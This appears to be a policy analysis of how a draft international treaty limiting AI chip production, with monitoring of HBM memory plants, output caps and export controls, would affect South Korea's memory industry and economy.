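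They chose HBM partly because only two or three companies dominate its production, and nobody could easily build a rival supply chain in secret. A large amount of HBM also helps distinguish an AI chip from, say, a smartphone chip. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) likewise lists HBM among the concentrated inputs that make new AI chips much easier to track than those already sold.

The draft's limit of sixteen H100s for unmonitored clusters covers memory as well as computing capacity, so any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes would have to be in a monitored facility. Patel and colleagues give 1,024 gigabytes as the planned memory of a single Nvidia Rubin Ultra, so two of these chips would exceed the limit.

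The supply of HBM may not stay so concentrated. Patel and colleagues wrote that the Chinese memory maker CXMT was rapidly expanding its HBM capacity and that Huawei's partners were at an earlier stage. Korea could reasonably insist that inspectors visit those plants too.

Scher and colleagues considered a ban on all new AI chips but decided to let monitored production continue. A ban would reduce the risk of smuggling, but it would sacrifice the benefits of using new chips for permitted purposes, such as running existing models. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that they weren't making AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that allowing production would let a country with plenty of chips break the agreement and move quickly. If governments dismantled the industry instead, the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild it.

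If the technical body could not track a factory's production, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until the body could. Governments that signed would therefore have a strong reason to prepare for inspections early. Monitoring of a production line would end if the company converted the line, under supervision, to another product.

It is unclear how many of these rules would apply directly to HBM. The draft defines an AI chip as a circuit designed primarily for AI computations, and a memory stack mostly stores data. But according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026), manufacturers now build the bottom layer of HBM4, the newest generation, with a process meant for logic chips, which lets them add circuits that calculate. A stack that did AI calculations itself might count as an AI chip.

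### Who may buy chips and machines

Treaty members could normally sell AI chips to one another, with the technical body keeping track, but the body would normally refuse sales to non-members. Members would also need permission to sell non-members any other advanced chip, which the draft defines as one made with a 28-nanometre process or finer. Current DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, generally falls within that definition, so Korean companies might need permission to sell laptop memory to a country that had not signed.

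Taiwan is a particular problem because Korean HBM typically goes there for packaging, but Taiwan's diplomatic position makes it hard to sign treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections, which it accepts without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If that failed, Korea would need special permission to supply its most important packaging partner.

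Korean manufacturers would probably object more to the rule on machinery. Any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, including tools for lithography, etching and advanced packaging, would need the unanimous approval of an Executive Council, even between members. The council would initially consist of the United States and China. If the annexes applied the rule to HBM tools, SK Hynix could not equip a new HBM line without the consent of both countries, and each has a memory company that competes with it, Micron in the United States and CXMT in China. The rule could therefore limit the Korean industry's growth even if Korea never agreed to an output cap.

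Scher and colleagues expect the council might later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". Korea's share of HBM production would be a good argument for a seat, though council members would have to pay for the technical body.

Transfer rules work only if somebody can check where the goods end up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American export controls assume such checks are possible but provide no way to make them. Factory records would help, but they would have to continue after packaging because, according to Patel and colleagues, users in China remove HBM from finished GPU packages to reuse it.

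### Caps, and a halt as the last resort

The draft treaty would also allow the Executive Council to limit the number of AI chips produced each year. Such limits would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. They are meant to stop a country from building so much capacity that it could leave the agreement and quickly develop superintelligence. The clause is optional and doesn't mention HBM, so a limit might affect Korean plants only through smaller orders from their customers.

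*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives production limits a more regular role. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls meant to prevent training runs above an agreed size. Governments would decide in advance how many chips companies could make and who could have them, then use supply-chain audits to detect violations.

The Chip Production Moratorium that Barnett and colleagues outline would be harsher still. They suggest using satellite images and electricity consumption to confirm that a factory has shut down. These methods could work for a whole plant, but they would not easily show that a memory company had stopped making HBM while still making ordinary memory.

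Koopmanschap and Barten treat a production halt as the worst case. Under their preferred system, inspectors would track each AI chip from fabrication to installation, transfers outside the agreement would be forbidden by default, and only factories that inspectors can't track would have to halt. They think this system would be technically sufficient today. If it failed, governments could stop all new production, because so few factories, packaging plants and HBM producers exist. That small number also makes monitoring practical, so they think a general halt probably wouldn't be necessary.

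They expect tracking to keep working even if dangerous models come to need much less computing power. Factory controls would weaken, because smaller and simpler factories, which are easier to hide, might then be enough.

Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which they warn may stop an agreement before the technical limits do. For Korea, these are the main problems. Governments might be able to halt a dozen factories quite easily once everyone had agreed, but that doesn't help persuade Korea, which has some of the most valuable ones, to agree.

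Agreeing to monitoring is a much smaller step than agreeing to an output cap. A monitored plant gives up some secrecy but can run at full capacity, while a plant under a tight cap has to turn away orders and lose revenue. A government could therefore sincerely welcome inspectors and still refuse any cap. Some of the milder advice would even suit Korean companies. Barnett wants governments to keep the chip industry concentrated and to let manufacturing equipment go only to countries that would probably accept monitoring, which would hinder new competitors.

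### Counting stacks

HBM starts much like any other DRAM. The factory makes many copies of a memory chip on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and later cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. For HBM, it also etches tiny holes through the wafer and fills them with metal, so that power and signals can pass from one layer to the next. These connections are called through-silicon vias, or TSVs. The factory then adds metal bumps to both sides of the wafer and stacks eight or twelve memory dies on a base die.

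To convert ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM, companies need extra tools for the TSV steps, and these tools are the main obstacle. Patel and colleagues explain that this is why the industry now measures HBM capacity by TSV capacity. Inspectors could do the same, concentrating on the TSV and stacking areas and leaving most of the plant alone. They would also need a second count, because the top die in each stack has no TSVs. Base dies would be convenient to count, since each stack has exactly one.

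Inspectors would have to open some of the boxes leaving a plant or work inside it, not just watch the gates. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh vehicles leaving certain missile factories, and sometimes x-ray them, without entering the site. But a missile is large and has a recognisable shape, whereas a lorry full of HBM may look much like a lorry full of ordinary memory.

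Even an honest count leaves gaps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 HBM wafers in a month and gets 480 good dies from each. That makes 4.8 million dies, enough for 400,000 stacks of twelve. A stack with a base die has twelve bonds between its layers, and one bad bond ruins it. If 99% of bonds succeed, the plant should finish about 355,000 good stacks:

400,000 × 0.99^12 ≈ 355,000

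Now suppose the plant ships only 330,000 stacks. The missing 25,000 would be enough for about 3,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. But if only 98.4% of the bonds had succeeded, failed bonds would account for the whole shortfall. Inspectors who didn't know the plant's true failure rate couldn't tell whether the missing stacks had failed or been smuggled out.

They could solve much of this by counting defective chips. The draft treaty counts a broken AI chip as a working one until officials certify that it has been destroyed, and an annex could apply the same rule to memory.

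As another check, an inspector could roughly estimate a plant's output from how many bonding machines it had and how often engineers serviced them. The Korean company Hanmi had a near-monopoly on these machines, which bond the layers together, when it withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's plants in April 2025 in a dispute over orders. Patel and colleagues thought that, without the engineers, SK Hynix would within months, or even weeks, have been unable to ship its main products.

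### Trade secrets

Inspectors would need to know the failure rate, which manufacturers keep secret because it reveals what each stack costs to make. In August 2025 Patel and colleagues thought Samsung's yields were worse than those of SK Hynix and Micron, and Samsung would be unlikely to want its customers to see the details. Shipping records would also show how much memory each customer had ordered, and perhaps which products that customer planned to launch.

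Inspectors inside the plant might see enough on a production line to help a competitor. Each manufacturer designs its own TSV layout, one of the main ways their products differ. SK Hynix also fills the gaps between layers with a material, developed with a supplier, that carries heat away better than the film its two main rivals use. Inspectors don't need to know either secret to count stacks.

The inspectors' nationality would therefore matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to check compliance in parallel, and SK Hynix would have good reason to worry about Chinese officials in a plant whose methods CXMT would like to copy. For inspections of chip designs, Scher and Thiergart suggest using a few experts from each country under strict information security. Cameras and seals could also replace some visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses over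 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals in this way.

Outside monitoring would not be entirely new to Samsung and SK Hynix. Deccan Chronicle's *US Weighs Annual China Chip Supply Approvals for Samsung, Hynix* mentions security and monitoring commitments that both companies made to Washington to keep supplying their factories in China. But TrendForce reports that those factories mainly make general-purpose chips, so the commitments did not put the companies' most valuable HBM methods at risk.

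### What the AI Basic Act would contribute

Korea's AI law would help a little with an agreement to limit AI training. Belfield describes 10^26 FLOP as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny of AI models, and Korean officials now work with the same figure, so they could negotiate a training cap in a unit they already use. Any experience the science ministry gains from checking companies' safety reports would also be useful under a treaty.

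This experience would be much less useful in a memory plant. The ministry's reports concern what a model might do, while factory inspectors would compare wafers, rejects and shipments. A limit on HBM would also have to be set in stacks or gigabytes rather than FLOP.

The Act's duties don't cover memory sales, so it doesn't let the ministry inspect HBM production, demand shipping records from a memory company or limit its output. The government would need new legislation even to carry out the monitoring in the draft treaty, and parliament would have to decide what foreign inspectors could see.

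## What would a cap on chip output cost Korea?

A deep cap would cost Korea more than almost any other country, because chips now earn about half of its export income. The effect of a modest cap on memory is less obvious. If every producer had to cut output at once, prices would rise, and Samsung and SK Hynix might earn more despite selling fewer chips. But Korea as a whole would still lose growth and investment, and the companies could easily lose their gain too.

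### Half of all exports

Samsung and SK Hynix make about three-quarters of the world's DRAM, according to *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026), a study by AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies. The study also cites a projection that Micron will reach 20 to 25% of HBM capacity. Since Chinese companies are still developing their own HBM, the two Korean firms should have most of the remaining 75 to 80%.

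These shares count each company's output, including what it makes outside Korea. SK Hynix makes 35 to 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi, China. If an agreement gave each country a quota for the factories on its own territory, China would control part of the Korean companies' allowance.

Korea's dependence on chips rose rapidly in 2026. In November, chips brought in $63 billion of the country's $121.6 billion in exports, according to trade ministry figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. The ministry's growth rates imply that chips accounted for about three-quarters of the increase in exports since November 2025.

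이 (2026), in *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체' [종합]*, reports Bank of Korea figures showing that computers, electronics and optical goods, a category that includes chips, made up a fifth of the economy in the first half of 2026. Between February and November, the bank nearly doubled its growth forecast for the year. SK hynix and Samsung Electronics both reported record third-quarter profits, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, and Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026).

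| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Chips' share of exports | 24.4% (2025) | 51.8% (November 2026) |
| Computers, electronics and optics as a share of GDP | 7.5% (average, 2022–25) | 20.7% (first half of 2026) |
| Growth forecast for 2026 | 2.0% (February 2026) | 3.9% (November 2026) |
| Growth forecast for 2027 | 1.8% (February 2026) | 4.1% (November 2026) |
| SK Hynix's quarterly operating profit | about 11 trillion won (third quarter, 2025) | 83 trillion won (third quarter, 2026) |
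| Samsung's quarterly operating profit | about 12 trillion won (third quarter, 2025) | 107 trillion won (third quarter, 2026) |

Samsung earned 107.4 trillion won, of which 106.5 trillion came from chips. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80%, which is unusually high for a manufacturer.

Shin Hyun-song, the governor of the Bank of Korea, expected Korean chip companies' operating profits to approach 700 trillion won in 2026, more than a fifth of national income. In *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*, Lee (2026) quotes him as saying that the money "will not disappear into a black hole", because it will return through corporate taxes, dividends and investment. At an assumed tax rate of 20%, that profit would bring the state roughly 140 trillion won.

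Much of this income comes from a memory shortage, which shows that scarcity can be very profitable for Korea. The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November (박, 2026, *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*), so Korea could earn more from the same quantity of chips.

But the shortage has also hurt some Koreans. Samsung's division for phones, televisions and appliances lost 0.8 trillion won in the third quarter, partly because it paid more for memory (박, 2026, *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실*). Household consumption fell by 0.2% in the same quarter, although the economy grew by 1%.

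Both companies are planning for more growth. SK Hynix intended to bring its M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026 and to start its first factory at Yongin in 2027. It expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. Samsung expects AI demand to exceed supply by even more in 2027.

### The San Francisco agreements

President Lee Jae Myung hosted an AI summit in San Francisco on 24 July 2026. In a speech that the government called the San Francisco AI Declaration, he said Korea aimed to become "an irreplaceable pillar of the global AI supply chain". Lee also promised that Korea would be a trusted manufacturing base for AI chips and a reliable supplier, according to *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* (Yi, 2026).

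The Korean government announced chip agreements worth $950 billion at the summit. That is more than five times Korea's total chip exports in 2025, but much of that value is not yet in firm orders.

| Agreement | Announced value | What the companies signed |
|---|---|---|
| SK Group and Nvidia | More than $500 billion over five years | A partnership covering both memory supply and data centres |
| SK Group and other technology companies | The rest of SK's $750 billion | Long-term memory supply agreements |
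| Samsung and Broadcom | About $200 billion over five years | A memorandum of understanding on memory, chip manufacturing and packaging |

TrendForce's *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026) describes the total as a framework for cooperation, not guaranteed revenue. The final amount will depend on how much customers order, what they pay, and whether new products pass their tests. Buyers could also renegotiate if AI spending falls short of expectations. Samsung's part is the least certain because it rests on a memorandum, which usually commits the parties to little more than further talks.

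SK Hynix's supply contracts are firmer. By October it had signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that these agreements usually run for five years, with deposits and an agreed price range. SK Hynix also said that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out until 2029, but that includes quantities still under negotiation.

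Korea therefore has to protect its obligations to customers as well as its factories. If a cap stopped SK Hynix from delivering, customers that had paid deposits would want compensation or an exemption. Lee had promised a reliable supplier, and would also have to explain why it was withholding chips.

Korea would also become a larger buyer of chips under plans announced at the summit. Separately from the $950 billion, companies announced about 5 gigawatts of AI data centres, which TrendForce equates with roughly two million Nvidia B200 processors. A cap on AI chips would make those data centres harder to equip.

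The state has also committed itself to expansion at home. A month before the summit, Lee announced three projects for chip factories, data centres and AI in machines such as robots. DealStreetAsia's *Samsung Elec, SK Group seal $950b deals* puts the investment at more than $576 billion.

### A minimum size for data centres

Korea's new law on AI data centres, due to take effect on 10 March 2027, measures computing hardware by the electricity it needs. The law sets a minimum size for receiving state support but no maximum size.

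The science ministry published the draft rules in November. According to 박 (2026), in *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화*, a data centre meets the size requirement if its AI equipment draws at least 5 megawatts, or if it draws at least 250 kilowatts and accounts for at least half of the power for all the computing equipment on the site. The centre must also meet an energy efficiency standard.

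At TrendForce's ratio, 250 kilowatts can power about 100 B200s. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring at a much lower level, sixteen H100s. A Korean company that expanded past the treaty's threshold would have to admit inspectors. If it kept expanding past the Korean threshold, it could also get faster permits and easier building rules.

The exemption from grid assessments stops at 50 megawatts. Larger centres are still allowed, and the ministry is planning a fast track for those that need a gigawatt or more. Operators will have to notify the ministry before they start building and again 30 days before they open. Those notices could help a future inspector find large clusters, though the ministry wants them for other reasons, such as catching companies that claim the benefits but never build.

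Some lawmakers want stricter permit rules for data centres. 한 (2026), in *정부는 AIDC 규제 완화 추진하는데…국회선 인허가 강화 움직임*, reports on two bills from members of the governing Democratic Party. One would make large data centres get permission from local government, after consulting residents. The other would narrow the shortcuts for building permits and favour sites that use locally generated power. Their sponsors are worried about noise, fires, schools and the electricity supply. These bills could slow the growth of computing in Korea, but support for them is weak evidence about attitudes to AI risk.

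### When selling less pays more

Whether an output cap hurts the companies under it depends on how strongly buyers react to higher prices, which economists measure by the *elasticity of demand*. An elasticity of −0.5 means that a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity buyers want by about 0.5%, while an elasticity of −2 means it falls by about 2%.

Suppose that every memory producer cuts output by 20%. If the elasticity stays the same at every price, the new price is:

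new price ÷ old price = (new output ÷ old output)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

At an elasticity of −0.5, the price is multiplied by 0.8^(−2), or about 1.56, so it rises by 56% and revenue rises by 25% (0.8 × 1.56 = 1.25). At −2, the price rises by only 12% and revenue falls by 11%. The dividing line is −1, where the higher price exactly makes up for the lost sales.

The calculation assumes that:

- all producers obey and cut by the same percentage;
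- memory is a single product with a single market price;
- demand itself doesn't change, and nobody has stocks to sell;
- no new producer enters the market.

A 20% cut needn't mean closing any factories. SK Hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by around 25% in 2027. If governments froze output at its 2026 level, DRAM makers would produce about 20% less in 2027 than they would have without the freeze.

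Profits would do slightly better than revenue, because making fewer chips should cost less. In the third quarter, SK Hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won and costs of about 21 trillion. With 25% more revenue, its profit would rise 31% if its costs stayed the same and 36% if they fell in line with output.

Nobody knows which elasticity is right. AMRO describes demand from data centres, consumer electronics and electric cars as highly price-elastic, which suggests a cap would lose Korea revenue. The 2026 boom seems to point the other way, since buyers kept asking for more memory as prices rose. But demand was also growing for other reasons, so the boom doesn't show how buyers would react to a price rise alone.

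The cost to Korea would probably also change over time. A cap might well raise Korean revenue in its first year or two and reduce it later. A company that has already designed an accelerator around a certain amount of HBM can't easily use less, and may pay almost anything to finish its data centre, but in a few years it can redesign the accelerator. 董 reports that some customers have begun to order stacks of eight layers instead of twelve, which lets them build more accelerators from the same amount of memory.

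The formula is unrealistic for deep cuts. With an elasticity of −0.5, it predicts that a 90% cut would multiply revenue by ten and the price by 100, a price no customer could afford. Under the Chip Production Moratorium that Barnett and colleagues outline, Korea would have no new AI memory to sell.

The effect on Korea also depends on which product governments cap. If they limited HBM, memory makers could charge more for it. If they limited finished accelerators, Nvidia and TSMC would have the scarce product, while SK Hynix and Samsung would have more HBM than their customers could use. The draft treaty's optional limit applies to finished accelerators, so Korea could end up selling less HBM without getting a higher price for it.

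The companies' one fallback would be to make more ordinary DRAM for servers and phones. HBM takes up more factory capacity per unit of memory, so a plant that made less of it could make considerably more DRAM. That would help Samsung's phone business but push down the price of ordinary memory.

### How Korea could lose the gain

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In every row, the existing producers together make 20% less memory.

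| What happens | Korean revenue at −0.5 | Korean revenue at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | +25% | −11% |
| Half of sales stay at the old price under contracts | +2.5% | −15% |
| Korea, with 75% of the market, makes the whole cut | +15% | −18% |
| New producers replace half of the missing output | −1% | −16% |
| Buyers also want 20% less at every price | −20% | −20% |

Contracts would take away most of the gain. More than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 is already under contracts that set a price range. The table treats contract prices as fixed, but the real ranges allow some increase, so SK Hynix would probably do better than the second row shows. Its gain would grow as these contracts expired, if the shortage lasted that long.

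A dispute over quotas would cost Korea less than it might seem, because at a demand elasticity of −0.5, Korea would still gain even if it made the entire cut by itself. Cheating is the greater danger. A producer that earns 80% on each sale has a strong incentive to make a few more stacks than its quota allows, and that incentive grows once the price has risen. Quotas would also divide the Korean companies. Quotas based on past sales would favor whichever company was ahead in HBM, and the other would want room to catch up.

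New Chinese producers, which AMRO notes have state support, are a more serious threat. If China stayed outside the agreement, higher prices would help pay for their factories. Korea would lose sales during the cap and face stronger competitors after it ended, so it could probably accept an agreement only if China joined.

Even if the companies gained, real GDP would grow more slowly, because it measures how much a country produces and leaves out changes in price. The category of computers, electronics and optics makes up a fifth of the economy, so a 20% fall in its output would lower GDP by about 4%, canceling roughly all the growth the Bank of Korea forecasts for 2027. A cap on HBM alone would lower GDP by less, because the category includes many other products.

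The forecast also relies on construction. The Bank of Korea expects new factories, data centres and HBM equipment to drive growth in 2027, but a company barred from raising its output would have little reason to build. Builders and equipment suppliers would lose orders without sharing in the higher memory price. Korea could have record chip profits and a shrinking economy, with households that were already spending less. The government could tax the profits and spend the money elsewhere, but SK Hynix's shareholders, who expect about 100 trillion won for 2026, would object.

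Customers would be angry because they would be paying for Korea's gain. A 25% increase in SK Hynix's revenue would cost its buyers, many of them American cloud companies, 26 trillion won a quarter, or about $20 billion. Even without a cap, the trade ministry already worries about rising protectionism in the United States and Europe, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). American courts have also punished agreements to raise memory prices. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, as SK Hynix was then called, pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices and agreed to pay fines of $300 million and $185 million.

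A treaty signed by the United States would remove much of this danger, because Washington would have accepted the higher prices in advance. Companies acting on their own would not have that protection.

### The production cuts of 2023

Memory makers have cut output before. When demand for phones and computers slumped after the pandemic, they were left with far too many chips. Micron and SK Hynix began to reduce production in late 2022, and Samsung joined them in April 2023.

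By the third quarter of 2023, Samsung's chip losses were shrinking. In results republished by TechPowerUp (2023), Samsung attributed the improvement in memory to a somewhat higher average price and more sales of expensive products. The whole company made an operating profit of 2.43 trillion won that quarter, and about 44 times as much three years later.

The episode shows that the three main producers can all cut output within a few months, and that prices can recover afterwards. It is weak evidence that a cap would make anyone richer. The producers were clearing a surplus and lost a great deal of money while doing so. Demand for AI memory also began to rise that year, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery came from the cuts. A cap in 2027 would instead restrict a market already short of memory.

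Korea still has a reason to be interested in a cap. AMRO reports that memory prices have fallen by 40 to 60% in past downturns, usually after companies had built too much capacity. A modern chip factory costs $15 billion to $25 billion, and Samsung and SK Hynix are expanding at the same time. If demand then falls short, they will have to cut output anyway, while competing with each other at low prices. An agreed cap on capacity would protect them from that, but they would lose sales if the boom continued.

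### Would slower AI reduce demand for memory?

The last row of the table may be the most realistic, because governments that feared AI enough to cap chips would probably restrict AI development too. Two Korea University professors disagreed about how such restrictions would affect memory sales when they spoke to iNews24 on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace.

Lee Seong-yeop thought that weaker competition between AI developers could reduce demand for data centres and GPUs, and therefore for HBM, though he presented this as a possibility to watch rather than a forecast. Choi Byung-ho disagreed, arguing that a developer that has used huge computing resources to improve a model needs huge resources again to study whether the model does what people intend. He said that slowing down is quite different from investing less in hardware, and that Korean companies might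 even sell more.

Choi is probably right about the early stages of a voluntary slowdown. Developers would still need chips to run existing models for their customers, and safety tests take a lot of computing. Seven weeks before his essay, Amodei said at the San Francisco summit that Anthropic had signed supply deals with Samsung and SK Hynix. King (2026), in *SK chair says Anthropic asked for supplies to make its own chips*, reports that Anthropic had also approached SK Hynix about memory for its own processors. In late October, SK Hynix said customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply, so calls for a slower pace had not visibly reduced orders.

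But none of the developers had yet been forced to slow down. Lee's argument looks stronger under a strict training cap. Companies buy accelerators partly to train larger models than their rivals, and safety research would have to grow enormously to replace that demand.

A strict training cap could therefore hurt Korea more than a mild output cap would. Suppose the training cap reduced demand by 20% at every price while factories kept making as much memory as before. At an elasticity of −0.5, the price would have to fall by 36% to sell it all, and revenue would also fall by 36%. If governments also made every producer cut output by 20%, the price would not change and revenue would fall by only 20%. In that situation, SK Hynix and Samsung might ask for an output cap themselves.

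## Has Korea accepted limits on its chips before?

Korea has complied with US limits on where its chips may go and on what equipment its factories in China may install. None of those limits restricted how many chips Korea could make in total. Korea also joined a US-led group on AI supply chains, which binds its members to very little. In June 2026, a US export control applied to an AI model that Koreans wanted to use.

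| Measure | Who imposed it | What Korea received or avoided | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on HBM sales, December 2024 | United States | Kept its access to American chipmaking tools | Destinations |
| Licences for Korean plants in China, from the end of 2025 | United States | Kept the plants running | Equipment, and so the growth of those plants |
| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | Nobody, since Korea chose to sign | A founding place in the group | Nothing |
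| Control on Anthropic's Mythos 5, June 2026 | United States | Nothing | Access to an AI model |
| Stricter checks on contract chipmaking, November 2026 | United States | Could still serve designers that Washington approves | Customers, by location and owner |

### Washington asks, then stops asking

Until late 2024, Korean companies could sell most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China freely. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, US rules from 2022 and 2023 restricted AI processors but largely left out memory, so Huawei could design its own processors and buy the HBM for them, mostly from Samsung.

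On 10 September 2024 Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export controls, asked Korea to change this. He told a conference in Washington that it was important to use the Korean companies' HBM capability "for our own and our allies' needs". The Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance* reports that he also wanted Korea to join new controls on quantum computing and chipmaking equipment. TrendForce noted that Korea depends heavily on the Chinese market. Estevez was asking Korea to choose who bought its HBM, and had no reason to want it to make less.

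Less than three months later, the United States imposed the restriction itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires an American licence for sending HBM to China or any other place under a US arms embargo. Officials normally approve the licence if the customer and its ultimate parent company are based outside those places, and otherwise normally refuse it. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

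The United States can regulate a sale between a Korean company and a Chinese one under its *foreign direct product* rules, through which it claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if the maker used American technology, software or tools. Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment to make all their chips. A company that ignored the rules would risk American penalties and perhaps lose access to tools it can't easily replace.

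The rule defines controlled HBM by its *memory bandwidth density*, which is the data a stack can move per second divided by the area it covers. A stack that moves 300 gigabytes a second and covers 100 square millimetres has a density of 3. The controls start at a density of 2, so they covered all the HBM in production at the time. Stacks below 3.3 may still go to China without a licence under strict conditions. CSIS says this exception allows HBM2, which dates from 2016, but nothing newer.

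One of those conditions resembles the stack counting that a chip treaty would need. If a Korean company sends older HBM to a Chinese-owned packaging plant, the plant must return the finished packages, and the company must count the stacks inside. If it finds a discrepancy of more than 1%, it must halt further shipments until it can explain the difference. If it can't, it has 60 days to report the discrepancy to the US government. Because this check begins after the stacks leave the memory factory, nobody needs to know the factory's secret failure rate, but the check also can't detect stacks that the factory never declared.

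HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the controls on the finished product instead. This mattered more in 2026, when Washington reportedly let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 processors each (Lokmat Times, *Korean chipmakers face critical trade-offs over China exports post Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The H200 uses HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix (Digital Watch, *South Korea faces mounting pressure from US AI chip tariffs*). Korean memory could therefore go to China inside an American company's product, while Samsung still needed a licence to sell similar memory directly to Huawei and would probably not get one.

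### How Seoul and the companies responded

The Korean trade ministry said that the United States had taken the measure "independently" for national security reasons, after close consultation with Korea. It did not protest the policy or adopt it as its own. The Asia Business Daily's *Minimizing Impact on Korean Companies from US HBM Export Controls* reports that the ministry expected some effect on HBM makers but thought they could minimise it by switching to export methods the new rules allowed. The ministry also planned to open advice desks for exporters.

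Samsung had more to lose than SK Hynix. China took about 20% of Samsung's HBM exports, whereas SK Hynix sold most of its HBM to the United States, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*. Korean chip exports to China then fell by 22.5% year on year in January 2025, to $5.6 billion, and by 31.8% in February, to nearly $4 billion, a combined drop of roughly $3.5 billion. Silicon UK's *South Korea Sees China Chip Exports Slump* attributes the fall mainly to the HBM controls, though the figures cover all chips and are also affected by prices.

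Korea had more choice about equipment. The December 2024 package exempted 33 countries from some of the new American controls on chipmaking machines. Japan and the Netherlands were among them because they had similar controls. Korea had no such controls, so Korean machines stayed under American jurisdiction even when shipped from Korea. American officials told CSIS that the exemption was meant to encourage Seoul to adopt them too. CSIS thought Seoul might prefer to remain under American law, because China would then have less reason to retaliate against Korea.

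If CSIS was right, being compelled helped Korea, because the government could tell Washington that Korean companies were complying and tell Beijing that it had not chosen the policy. For the same reason, Korea might find it easier to accept a chip limit that Washington imposed than to sign a treaty that set one.

Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *US export ban on China-bound HBM likely to have mixed impact* (2024) thought the American ban could also help Korean companies in the long run by slowing China's chip industry, although the companies would lose potential sales. By May 2026, some analysts worried that the American controls were weakening. Cho Yeon-joo of NH Investment & Securities said that easing the limits on certain lithography machines would hurt Korean memory makers, because Chinese companies could also use those machines to make advanced DRAM. Park Jae-geun, a professor at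 Hanyang University, saw little direct threat unless China obtained the most advanced lithography machines, which he didn't expect Washington to allow.

### Permission to run factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory plants in China that depend on American equipment. When Washington restricted such equipment, it exempted them. In October 2023 it named the two companies' plants *validated end users*, which let them bring in equipment without a separate licence each time. The Korean trade ministry expected that month's new controls to have almost no effect on them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Additional US AI Semiconductor Export Controls Have Limited Impact on Korean Companies*. In December 2024 the ministry was still assuring companies that this status would protect their plants.

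The protection lasted a little over two years. On 29 August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the status from Samsung's plant and from two belonging to SK Hynix, one of which, in Dalian, was still registered under the name of its former owner, Intel. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the formal notice as *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* explains that from 31 December the plants would need licences to receive controlled items, even from their own parent companies.

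Yearly licences replaced the open-ended permission. In October 2026 Samsung said it was closely coordinating upgrades to its plants in China with Washington, and SK Hynix said it was installing equipment in Dalian with American agreement, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026).

But SK Hynix wanted to do more in Dalian than Washington would license. Its plant there makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, and has a cleanroom built in 2023 with empty space for more machines. The Commerce Department has said since August 2025 that it doesn't plan to license equipment that would expand or upgrade chip plants in China. SK Hynix argues that filling a room it has already built is not an expansion. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) reports that by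 early November 2026 officials had neither approved nor formally refused the request, and that a separate licence for maintaining the plant in 2027 was still under negotiation.

Of the limits Korean chipmakers have faced, this one is the closest to an output cap, because a plant that can maintain its machines but not add or improve them will produce roughly what it does now. But the policy doesn't cap the company's total output, let alone the industry's. It applies to plants in China, and the US government would welcome the same company building more elsewhere. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two factories in New York, partly with money from higher production in Dalian.

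The argument about the empty room would probably come up again under a treaty. A cap could count chips shipped, machines installed or factory floor space, and a company will favour whichever measure leaves it the most room to grow. SK Hynix has several unfinished projects in Korea, so a ceiling based on existing capacity would raise the question of whether half-built factories count.

Uncertainty about future permission has also encouraged the companies to invest sooner. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported that both were increasing equipment spending in China through 2027 even as their future access to Western tools became less predictable. If governments spent years negotiating a chip cap, producers could similarly rush to expand the capacity on which their quotas would depend.

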